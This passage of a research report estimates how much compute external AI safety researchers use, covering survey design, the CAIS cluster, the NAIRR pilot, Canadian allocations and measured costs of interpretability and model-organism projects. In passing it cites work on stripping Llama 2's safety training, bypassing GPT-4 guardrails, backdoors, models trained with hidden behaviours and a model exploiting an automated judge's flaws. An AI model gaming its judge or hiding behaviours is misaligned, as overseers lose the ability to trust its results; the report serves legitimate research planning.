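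Some people in MATS were spending far more at about the same time. In *mats 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant from early 2026 recalls a compute budget of $1,000 per person per week, which the participant and a teammate exceeded by $3,000. A few people running reinforcement learning experiments (training a model through rewards) spent over $40,000 in three months. Both accounts could be accurate, because querying existing models a few thousand times takes much less compute than training models repeatedly.

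The MATS participant once expected to be able to pay for such experiments out of a salary, but now thinks this is largely impossible. A survey taken before the programme would therefore have recorded much lower demand for compute than one taken afterwards. The later answer may overstate the need, because MATS was paying and the participant admits that the team could have been a lot more frugal.

### What a usable survey would need

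A survey of safety researchers' compute should start with a list of the people it is trying to reach. Bo and colleagues' survey is a good model. They invited people who had attended a large AI safety and ethics conference and had either published a paper or held a senior post, then added people who had written prominent papers and openly recruited others on social media. Their sample included people in nonprofits and industry, but 71% were academics and 91% lived in North America or Europe. A compute survey could add staff lists, grant recipients and alumni of training programmes. It should also include people who applied for compute unsuccessfully, because a provider's survey of its users always misses them. The list would need regular updating, since MATS alone now takes about 120 people at a time.

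The field is small enough for a survey to be manageable. If there were 400 external technical researchers, responses from about 200 chosen at random would put a percentage within 5 points of the true figure, at the usual 95% confidence level, and 80 would put it within about 10. AE Studio collected 125 responses to its survey by posting on forums and donating $40 to charity for each one. One person who gave up on the survey found it long and suspected that it mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio disagreed, saying that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work. A new survey should be short and report how many people it invited, so that readers can judge who is missing.

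Total compute use is harder to estimate than a percentage because a few people may account for most of it. Suppose 20 of the 400 researchers each use 100,000 GPU-hours a year and the other 380 each use 2,000, for a true total of 2.76 million. A random sample of 80 would contain four heavy users on average, but it could easily contain two or six, which would give an estimated total of about 1.8 million or 3.7 million. A survey can avoid this problem by contacting every known heavy user and sampling only the rest. Gelles and colleagues found that heavy users were also the ones who most wanted more compute, so missing a few of them would also distort an estimate of unmet demand.

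Survey questions should cover GPU-hours, chip type and money spent on companies' models, separately for interpretability, evaluation and training. They should ask about whole projects, including failed and preliminary runs. CSET's public repository, *Compute Survey 2022*, documents its survey's variables, some of which a new survey could reuse. Evaluation needs particular attention because most research on access to compute concerns developing AI rather than evaluating it, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage limits. Such a tester could be unable to finish an evaluation even with plenty of money.

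The MATS participant made much faster progress after switching from running 2 GPUs for eight hours to running 32 for half an hour, although both use 16 GPU-hours. A survey should therefore also ask how many GPUs people can get at once and how long they wait for them.

A survey could help measure unmet demand by asking researchers which projects they dropped or shrank in the past year for lack of compute, roughly how much compute each would have needed, and what they did instead. A description of a specific experiment and the approximate compute it needed is much better evidence than a tick next to "very useful". Asking the same researchers again after some had received more compute would pick up some of the projects they had never considered.

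Finally, a survey should make researchers choose between compute and other uses of the same money. MATS once asked its alumni a similar question about pay, which was the lowest stipend for which they would still have taken part. The average answer was $2,160 a month, about a third of what MATS had been paying. MATS cut the stipend by a quarter, which allowed it to admit about 18 more people. Rocket and colleagues point out that the alumni answered with hindsight and that the question did not reach anyone put off by the original stipend.

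A survey could ask how much GPU time a group would want in return for giving up $10,000 of its salary budget. A group that wanted at least $25,000 worth values extra compute at 40 cents on the dollar and would be better off with cash. A group that would accept $8,000 worth probably has trouble buying compute, perhaps because of the university purchasing rules that Langosco complained about. Repeating the question with larger sums would show roughly where each group runs out of experiments worth paying for.

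## Usage records of shared clusters

Operators of shared clusters can log each project's compute use, but they rarely publish the logs. CAIS, which runs the best-known cluster for AI safety research, has published how many people used the cluster and how many papers they wrote, but apparently not how many GPU-hours they used. National programmes publish more, but mostly about the compute they awarded, and they don't usually separate safety research from other research.

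### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its cluster in February 2023. By November, around 200 people had joined to work on 63 projects, and they had produced 32 papers (Center for AI Safety, 2023). By the end of 2024, the totals had reached around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them new that year (Center for AI Safety, 2024). These totals are cumulative, so the 350 includes anyone who has since stopped using the cluster.

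The number of papers produced using the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster doesn't indicate how much compute they used, because the projects vary too much. An earlier version of the cluster's web page listed work on getting past GPT-4's safety guardrails, a lie detector for language models and a method for spotting Android malware. In one project, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 on a budget of a few hundred dollars, which would buy 100 to 200 GPU-hours at $2 per GPU-hour. The list also includes papers by CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, so outside researchers didn't have the whole cluster, but CAIS hasn't published their share.

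The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has limited who can apply to use its cluster. Its undated online form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited, though others could apply. CAIS evidently then added a notice that it was not accepting any applications. Since 2025 or earlier, it has limited new outside users to Schmidt Sciences grantees. Newcomers must also ask their principal investigator (the academic in charge of the project) to contact an administrator, according to the user guide, *Getting Started*, so someone who works alone has no obvious way to get access. CAIS still lists the cluster as an active project on its *CAIS Field Building* page.

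The cluster's size is uncertain. CAIS long described it as 256 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, and still did so in 2025, but its current page lists 80 A100s. CAIS does not appear to have explained the difference or said when it arose. Access was already limited to Schmidt Sciences grantees when the page listed 256, so the lower number doesn't explain that limit.

WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software, gives a speed measurement for "an initial 10-node cluster" (ten machines) in its case study *Center for AI Safety*. Oracle, which hosts the cluster, puts eight GPUs in each of its A100 machines, so ten would hold exactly 80. The match could be a coincidence, because WEKA may only have meant the machines on which it first installed its software.

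### From GPU counts to GPU-hours

Without the logs, it is only possible to calculate how much time the cluster could have provided. From February to November 2023, 256 GPUs running continuously would have supplied 256 × 24 × 274, or about 1.68 million GPU-hours. Split evenly among 63 projects, that is about 26,700 GPU-hours each, worth roughly $53,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Actual use must have been lower, because the calculation assumes that all 256 GPUs were available from the first day, that none broke down or went unreserved, and that CAIS's staff used none of them. It also assumes that all 63 projects started in February, although CAIS added users throughout the year.

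Even if the total were right, the average of 26,700 GPU-hours might not be close to what any project used. If the projects were about as uneven as the language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues studied, where the top fifth had roughly 85% of the reported GPU capability, then 13 projects would have used an average of about 110,000 GPU-hours and the other 50 about 5,000. The Llama 2 project would be far below both figures.

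At its listed size of 80 GPUs, the cluster can supply at most about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, less than a third of the earlier maximum. If 150 people share it, each gets about half a GPU on average, or 4,700 GPU-hours a year. Researchers don't spread their use evenly over the year. One could use the whole share by running 16 GPUs for twelve days, or by doing about ten runs of the kind that a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could manage, with four GPUs for five days. The average therefore understates what a researcher can run at one time, provided that people don't all need their share in the same week.

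CAIS could replace estimates of its cluster's use with measurements. The cluster uses Slurm, a common scheduling program that can record each job's GPUs, running time and waiting time. A table of GPU-hours by project, with names removed, would be the best evidence of how much compute external safety researchers use.

### GPUs waiting for data

Some of the GPU-hours that researchers reserved were wasted, according to WEKA, the cluster's storage supplier. WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* describes GPUs sitting idle during training because the old storage system could not deliver data fast enough. Training often reads millions of small files, and the system spent much of its time looking up where each one was. WEKA also quotes Steven Basart of CAIS as estimating that 80% of the fast disk storage built into the GPU machines was unused.

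WEKA's software pooled those disks into one shared system. WEKA reports that this cut CAIS's storage costs by 90% and made storage five times as fast. Users had caused some of the trouble by keeping separate copies of the same datasets. One user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of data during a training run. CAIS now sets storage quotas.

WEKA was advertising its product, and its two accounts don't quite agree. In the longer one, Basart puts the unused share at 70%, and WEKA identifies the old system as Oracle's own file service. It mentions Lustre, a different system, only as an option that CAIS considered and turned down. In the shorter one, WEKA blames "legacy lustre storage". The shorter account also gives a rise from 20% to 100% under the heading "Increased GPU utilization", but those percentages are for disk space. WEKA doesn't publish the share of time that GPUs spent waiting before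 or after the change.

The claimed sixfold growth in users is also doubtful. WEKA compares an average of 30 researchers "at any given time" before the change with more than 200 afterwards. CAIS's figure of 200, from November 2023, counted everyone who had ever joined. If WEKA's later figure also counts all accounts, WEKA has compared the number of researchers active at one time with a cumulative total.

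Still, the basic problem is common, and Basart had little reason to invent it. If jobs spent a quarter of their time waiting for data, 256 GPUs would do the work of 192, but the scheduler would record all 256 as busy. Users would face longer queues and might well conclude that CAIS needed more GPUs, when it could have relieved much of the shortage by fixing the disks.

### The American national pilot

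The largest public programme with a compute estimate is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched it in January 2024 to give researchers time on federal supercomputers and on equipment contributed by companies. Research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI was a stated priority.

CSET estimated the pilot's compute from published specifications. It added up the peak 16-bit speeds of the processors in six federal computing resources and got 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second), equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The pilot had allocated about 3.3 million hours to AI projects. CSET excluded 750,000 hours that were not tied to a particular system and multiplied the rest by the speed of the hardware they were allocated on, which gave 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

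The first figure makes the pilot look much bigger than the last. At full capacity, the six resources would perform 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten days, but the pilot had access to only a small part of their time because many were already nearly full with other scientific work.

Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provided 87.5% of the total capacity and was due to close in October 2024. It was of little use for ordinary projects because applicants needed work that would use at least a fifth of it, or about 5,500 GPUs. The other five resources together were equivalent to about 600 H100s.

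The 3.3 million hours include both GPU-hours and node-hours, and a single Summit node has six GPUs, so the FLOP total is easier to compare with other clusters. An A100 at its peak speed of about 310 trillion FLOP/s would take 2.8 million hours to do that many operations. The initial NAIRR allocations therefore equaled about fifteen months of computing on the CAIS cluster at its larger size, and they had to serve every field that uses AI, including aquatic science and the identification of farm pests.

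CSET counted only the resources that the pilot had by April 2024, and companies have since added a lot. The cloud company Voltage Park states in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is contributing one million H100-hours, which at peak speed is roughly equal to CSET's entire total.

| Source of compute | Most it could provide, in A100-hours |
|---|---|
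| CAIS, 80 A100s for one year | 0.7 million |
| CAIS, 256 A100s for one year | 2.2 million |
| Initial NAIRR allocations counted by CSET | 2.8 million |
| Voltage Park's contribution to NAIRR | 2.4 to 3.2 million, depending on the H100 model |

All four figures assume that chips run at full speed for every available hour.

### Requests, awards and safety projects

In the first round of the National AI Research Resource pilot, NSF and the Department of Energy gave computing time to 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said 50 projects had received positive reviews, but there weren't enough resources for all of them. If the 50 included the 35 winners, about 30% of the positively reviewed projects received no computing time.

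A year later the total was much higher. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. Reviewers had therefore approved at most 58% of requests, but some of the rest were presumably still waiting, since a decision could take up to three months.

Approved projects don't always get the compute they requested. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) explains that a committee matches successful proposals to machines and may change the amount or type of compute, on reviewers' advice or because of what is available. According to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a good project that is too big for its chosen machine will move to another that can meet the need "to the extent possible". A project that received a tenth of its request would therefore still count as approved. Unlike Canada, the pilot doesn't seem to have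 published the total GPU-hours requested alongside the total awarded.

No one seems to have published how much of the compute went to safety research, either. Antypas breaks down GPU-hours by scientific field. Language model safety was among the topics in the first round, and Antypas highlighted a University of Washington project on removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and a University of Utah project on the robustness of compressed language models. In a 2026 introduction for applicants, the NAIRR Pilot lists security and trust as a focus area, alongside scientific automation, sensitive data, simulation and training.

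The pilot's website lists each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, so two people could make a fair estimate without new data by reading the abstracts, independently marking the safety projects and adding up the hours. The total would depend heavily on which projects they counted as safety, because "trustworthy AI" can cover anything from research on deceptive models to work on a more reliable crop classifier.

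The programme is now becoming permanent. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (UC San Diego Today) reported that NSF launched an operations centre on 1 September 2026, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its counterpart in Texas. NSF is paying $35 million for the centre. *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) describes the centre's job as connecting researchers to computing power. Its staff are still working out how the permanent resource will operate.

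### Who uses the national machines

National clusters are open to researchers at thousands of American institutions, but a fairly small group of universities uses most of the computing time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, people at R1 universities, the top category of American research universities, accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time.

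Those two percentages are close together, and the average R1 user took only about 1.2 times as much computing time as the average user from elsewhere. Once people had an account, the type of university made little difference on average, but there was a bigger gap in who became a user at all. Researchers at smaller institutions may not know about these machines, may lack staff to help them apply, or may do less work that needs them.

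These figures cover all sciences and end before the NAIRR pilot began, so the pilot's mix may differ. CAIS's cluster doesn't look more evenly spread, though. The earlier version of its page listed 16 professors whose work the cluster supported, all at major research universities, including two at Berkeley and two at Stanford.

Independent safety researchers are even less likely to appear in the national records. NAIRR applicants must be based in the United States and use an institutional email address. A nonprofit with its own domain might meet the email requirement, but a person on a small grant with only a Gmail account could not. A low number of independent researchers among the users would therefore be weak evidence of how much compute they need.

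Britain has public AI clusters too, but there appear to be no published records of how much safety researchers use them. The nearest recent evidence is *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of how the UK allocates shared research computing, which included a survey on how people estimate their needs and how fair they find the allocation. Only ten people replied. Six were system administrators, facility managers or research software engineers, and four came from funders, policy bodies and institutions. They see many users' habits every day, so they can usefully describe padded requests and waste, but they can't supply a figure for demand.

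### Refusals, queues and closed applications

The Canadian figures are the best available test of whether a gap between requests and awards proves a shortage, as people often argue. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada publishes requests and awards for ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs, and in 2025 it had more CPU capacity than applicants asked for.

| Canadian clusters | Growth in capacity, 2024 to 2025 | Growth in requests | Share of requests granted, 2024 | Share granted, 2025 |
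|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 201% | 10% | 43% | 84% |
| GPUs | 216% | 83% | 21% | 31% |

The Alliance had CPUs to spare but granted only 84% of the amount requested, because it trims requests according to reviewers' scores and gives nothing to the weakest applications. The 31% for GPUs should therefore be compared with 84% rather than 100%, which still leaves a large gap.

The CPU figures also weaken the objection that people will ask for any amount of something free. When CPU capacity tripled, requests rose by only a tenth, so most researchers evidently had a rough idea of how much they could use. The pattern for GPU requests was quite different. Perhaps many GPU users had been holding back because they expected a refusal, or perhaps AI work was growing fast. One year's change is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

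Researchers whose requests are not granted may still be able to run their experiments, however. The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity in 2025, and anyone with an account can use whatever is free. It reports that many groups without an award use at least as much compute as the minimum award this way. They wait longer and do best with short, small jobs, which suits some projects much better than others.

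Queues are harder to interpret because they can come from either a temporary peak in demand or a lasting shortage of GPUs. Suppose a cluster has 80 GPUs, and its users need 60 on average but 120 in the weeks before a conference deadline. A long queue builds up before the deadline and clears afterwards, and every job eventually runs. At a second cluster of the same size, users need 100 GPUs all year, so the queue grows until some people stop submitting jobs. Both clusters have a queue just before the deadline. Telling the two situations apart takes months of waiting times, and even those understate the second cluster's shortage because they leave out the jobs people never submitted.

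Queue times also depend on how many GPUs each job needs at once. Basart describes some CAIS users who run many small simulations, each on a single GPU, and others who work on large language models. A job that needs 32 GPUs at once may wait for days while single GPUs come free and go to smaller jobs. In that case, the cluster might need better scheduling more than additional chips.

CAIS's closed application form is evidence that it expects more applicants than it can serve, and CAIS has cited its limited capacity. That capacity may include staff as well as GPUs, since CAIS also provides a team to support its users. The closed form doesn't collect names or projects, so there will be no waiting list to count later. Once CAIS restricted entry to Schmidt Sciences grantees, the number of applications no longer indicated demand, because most people who wanted compute were not eligible to apply.

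The 15 or so projects that NAIRR turned away in its first round are stronger evidence of unmet demand than any of these, because independent reviewers had judged them worth supporting. If the researchers dropped the work, all the compute they would have used counts as unmet demand, but if they got time in a later round or used a university cluster, the shortage only delayed their work by some months. None of these programmes seems to have published a follow-up of the people it turned away.

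## Reported costs of interpretability and model organism projects

Cluster records combine all users' jobs, so figures for the compute used by a single project have to come from the researchers who ran it. Some papers state the hardware and running time of their experiments, usually in an appendix. For interpretability and model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a harmful trait so that researchers can study it), the reported compute ranges from about 13 GPU-hours to the equivalent of more than 100,000.

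### Interpretability without training

The interpretability projects that use the least compute run an existing model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies function vectors (patterns of activation that push a model towards a particular task), reports its compute use by stage. For each of six models, recording activations took about half an hour on an H100, and extracting 1,536 vectors took three or four hours. Adding the vectors back into the model and checking its answers, in about 98,000 configurations, took 10 to 18 hours. The total was 15 to 24 hours per model, most of it spent repeating one small computation many times.

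In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model can detect a concept, such as bread, inserted into its activations. They also ran smaller replications on models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The whole project took about 600 GPU-hours on H100-class chips. They saved compute by reading the probability of "yes" directly from the model, which they estimate takes several orders of magnitude less compute than sampling enough answers to measure such small shifts in that probability.

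*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports 2,996 GPU-hours on A100s and GH200s (a chip of the H100's generation). It examined methods that use a language model to describe activations in words. The total includes training additional models to reconstruct text from activations, listed in entries of 96 or 192 hours each.

### Training sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches a recognisable concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives about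 24 hours for one SAE on an A100 with half the memory.

For Gemma 2 2B, the work has four steps:

1. **Run the model.** It has 2.6 billion parameters, so at two FLOP per parameter per token, 500 million tokens take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Stopping at a middle layer saves about half.
2. **Store the activations.** One layer produces 2,304 numbers per token. At four bytes each, that is 4.6 terabytes.
3. **Train the SAE.** Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features, each with 2,304 weights going in and 2,304 coming out, or 340 million weights in total. At six FLOP per weight per token, training takes 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
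4. **Repeat.** The model has 26 layers, and researchers often train SAEs at three places in each. Covering all 78 places at five levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once) would take 390 SAEs, or 4,680 A100-hours at 12 hours each.

Running the model takes at least as much computation as training one SAE, so a group that wants many SAEs for the same layer saves a lot by running the model once and storing the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The disks must be fast, though, because slow ones can leave GPUs idle, as WEKA described on the CAIS cluster. Training one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without delays required reading more than a gigabyte per second. A group that already knows exactly which SAEs it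 wants has less reason to store activations.

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on a much larger scale, releasing more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that cover every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27B model. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. One of the wider SAEs processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

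Gemma Scope used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute of about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. A100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 140,000 GPU-hours for that, which would cost $280,000 at $2 per hour. CAIS's 80 A100s could do it in ten or eleven weeks. Storage would be harder to find, because Gemma Scope's activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). For the 9B model, the activations from 8 billion tokens took about 110 terabytes for one of the three places in one layer.

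### The cost of finding every feature

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all its features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet.

Later methods reduced the compute needed for individual tools. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained tools that span several layers. The computation for such tools normally grows with the square of the number of layers, but they used sparse kernels, code that skips inactive features, to make it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also started these tools from finished single-layer ones, and adapted SAEs from base models to chat models instead of training new ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that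 the release still involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

None of this refutes Anthropic's estimate. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the first Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, but it covered every layer, which is much easier than finding every feature. McDougall and colleagues still list measuring how much SAEs miss as an open problem.

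Researchers' interest in finding every feature has probably changed more than the compute required to do so. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at, or kept close to, random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability. Much of the training was therefore unnecessary for reaching those scores, and the scores can't show whether more compute helps find a model's real features. Anthropic's remark is thus a poor basis for estimating how much compute external researchers need.

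Most external researchers can also reuse sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google and others have released. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated SAEs from several public suites on at most 150,000 activations each, far fewer than the billions of tokens used to train them. Reuse doesn't help researchers who want to test a new kind of SAE or study a model that has no public suite.

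### What makes a model organism expensive

A small set of model organisms can cost less than $100 in compute. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five organisms and five harmless controls, all made from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Each took 80 to 150 minutes on one H100, so all ten took 13 to 25 GPU-hours, or $40 to $75 at $3 per GPU-hour.

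The low cost depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers in memory for every weight, so an 8-billion-parameter model usually needs more than the 80 GB on a large GPU, while LoRA fine-tuning of the same model fits on one. LoRA saves less time than memory because every training example must still pass through the whole model. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), LoRA reduced GPU-hours for two types of model but increased them for a third, which needed a longer training schedule.

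Using LoRA to save compute can also change the result. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model can pick up another model's trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training only on number sequences the other model wrote. The effect rose and then fell as they enlarged the LoRA weights, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A group that had only enough compute for LoRA at one setting might have reached the wrong conclusion about how general the effect was.

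Compute use depends on the size of the base model, but doesn't always rise with it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports 20 to 75 minutes per organism on an H100 or H200, depending on model size. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning took about 1 GPU-hour for a 3-billion-parameter model and about 15 each for the 7-billion and 14-billion models. The amount of training text, its length and how fully the job uses the GPU can easily affect compute use more than a doubling in model size.

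*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five random seeds (different random starting points for the same training run) for model organisms of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for those of 70 billion, because of limited compute. Its results for the largest models therefore can't show how much the outcome would change if the training were repeated.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute for a given model size because the model has to generate its own training data. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against an automated judge to see which of the judge's flaws it would exploit. In each run, the model generated 76,800 answers and the judge graded all of them. A run took 4.8 GPU-hours, two to four times as many as the LoRA runs on Qwen3-8B, a model five times the size.

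Compute use increases most when a project studies pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that pretraining each version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took six or seven days on 32 H100s, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning one took 16 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment. Each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GH200-hours, or $35,000, to train.

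Studying a safeguard can take much more compute than applying it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data added less than 1% to training compute, but testing the filter required pretraining models with and without it. The project relied partly on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and on Isambard, a British public cluster, so its cash cost would be a poor measure of the compute it used.

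The number of variants can affect compute use more than any of these factors. Nief and colleagues trained about 10,000 LoRA models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each taking just under an hour. They needed this many because they varied the animal, the size of the LoRA weights and the prompt, usually with six seeds for each combination. Including an allowance for failed runs, the total was about 12,000 GPU-hours, which is still less than was used for a single model in *Alignment Pretraining*.

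Each model organism also needs testing. Nief and colleagues' standard test collected 5,000 responses from a model, and other projects pay to have a company's model grade the answers. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audited models that train on their own output, spent $1,465 on its three main audits, with far more going to sampling answers than to training. Researchers can avoid the training cost by using organisms that others have shared, such as the models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (2026), but they still have to pay for testing.

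### The projects compared

Dollar figures depend on how fully a project uses the machines it rents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 368.6 A100-hours for training 108 LoRA models to help detect attacks on AI agents. On a rented eight-GPU machine, this training costs about $1,012 if all eight GPUs are busy and $8,093 if only one is. GPU-hours are therefore safer to compare when the chips are similar.

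| Project | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | GPU-hours | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* | 8 billion | H100 | 13–25 for all ten | LoRA organisms and controls |
| *Kernel-Level Evidence* | 3–8 billion | A100 | 369 in total | 108 LoRA attack detectors |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 32–72 billion | H100-class | about 600 in total | Inserting concepts and reading the model's response |
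| Korznikov and colleagues | 2 and 8 billion | A100 | about 12 per SAE | SAE training |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions* | 1.7 billion | H100 | 4,600–5,400 per version | Pretraining |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion | GH200 | about 20,000 per model | Pretraining |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2–27 billion | TPU | about 140,000 (A100 equivalent) | Public SAE suite |

Model size alone is a poor predictor of how much compute these projects use. The project with the largest models used far less compute than it took to pretrain the smallest model. The table includes only projects whose authors chose to report their compute, so it shows how much such work can use but can't give an average for the field.

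### Final runs and total compute

A compute statement often covers only the runs that produced the published results. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, includes a question about whether the full project needed more compute than those runs, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) shows. Authors can answer without giving a number. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) lists failed jobs, relaunches and extra seeds as additional uses of compute but gives no total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* answers "No" to the question about full compute reporting and gives only some running times.

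Nobody seems to have counted how many papers leave out the compute used in exploratory runs, but it must be most of them. Chen and colleagues checked 240 language-processing papers that reported their GPUs and found that 61.7% gave no sign of how much they had used them, such as running time or number of runs. Those papers can't have reported exploratory compute, and many of the others probably gave only the length of a final run. Authors often have the information. Hao and colleagues obtained GPU-hours for 281 of 312 papers by asking the first authors.

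The few safety projects that do report enough detail differ widely:

- Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU-hours, of which pilots took only 25.
- *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that preliminary and unreported runs roughly doubled the compute of its original experiments.
- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) covers a small project on classifying unsafe prompts that paid for 109 GPU-hours, at a total cost of $88.60. Training for the main experiment took 45 of them.
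- *Steerable but Not Decodable* used about 250 GPU-hours in all, while its six models should have needed 90 to 144.
- Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that final experiments were roughly 20% of their 600 GPU-hours.

The total was therefore between about 1.1 and 5 times the final runs, and in most cases at least double. Some of this spread comes from differences in what the projects counted. The 109 hours in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* include setup, downloads and follow-up experiments. The estimate in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* assumes that every experiment worked the first time, and the paper calls its total a lower bound and says the real figure was probably far higher.

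Peer review can add compute that a budget drawn up before submission would mostly miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used about 4,200 GPU-hours on experiments added after review, including exploratory runs. A single seed of its original language-model training had taken 8 to 24 GPU-hours.

Studies of model developers find even larger gaps between the compute used for final training runs and the total. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured 8.34 million GPU-hours of language model development and found that 82% went to experiments, failed runs and tuning, so counting only the final runs would understate the total about fivefold. This share was 68.5% for pretraining and higher for the later stages, which resemble the fine-tuning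 used to create most model organisms. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that training the final versions of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4% of the project's compute, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%.

A developer's ratio doesn't apply directly to a safety group's budget, because the two count comparisons between designs differently. Developers compare many designs to produce one model, and most of those comparisons count as development, but in a safety paper the comparisons are often the published result.

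### Two worked budgets

Suppose a group wants to compare a new SAE design with a standard one on a 2-billion-parameter model. It plans to train both designs at three layers and four sparsity levels, which requires 24 SAEs at 12 A100-hours each. It will also train another 12 SAEs to repeat one sparsity level with two more seeds.

A second group wants to make model organisms for four hidden traits, with a control for each, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Each run takes about 2 H100-hours, and the group wants to train every organism and control with five seeds.

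Both budgets assume an hour of testing per trained model, failed runs equal to 15% of training (close to Moshi's share), and exploratory work that costs as much as all the planned work.

| Item | SAE project, A100-hours | Organism project, H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each planned model | 24 × 12 = 288 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Repeats with other seeds | 12 × 12 = 144 | 32 × 2 = 64 |
| Tests | 36 × 1 = 36 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
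| Failed runs | 65 | 12 |
| Pilots and tuning | 468 | 120 |
| **Total** | **1,001** | **252** |
| Cost | $2,002 at $2 an hour | $756 at $3 an hour |

A budget for one successful run of each model would have been too small by a factor of 3.5 in the SAE project and 16 in the organism project. The organism group used 236 GPU-hours beyond those runs, including 104 for extra seeds and tests that it could have planned for. The group may also need a few hundred dollars for a company's model to grade the answers.

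Exploratory work is the least certain item. If the planned work were 90% of the total, roughly as in Lyu and colleagues' project, the SAE group would need about 520 GPU-hours and the organism group about 130. If it were 20%, as in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' project, the SAE group would need 2,340 and the organism group 600. With four A100s, which the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use for days at a time, the SAE project would take 5 to 24 days of continuous running.

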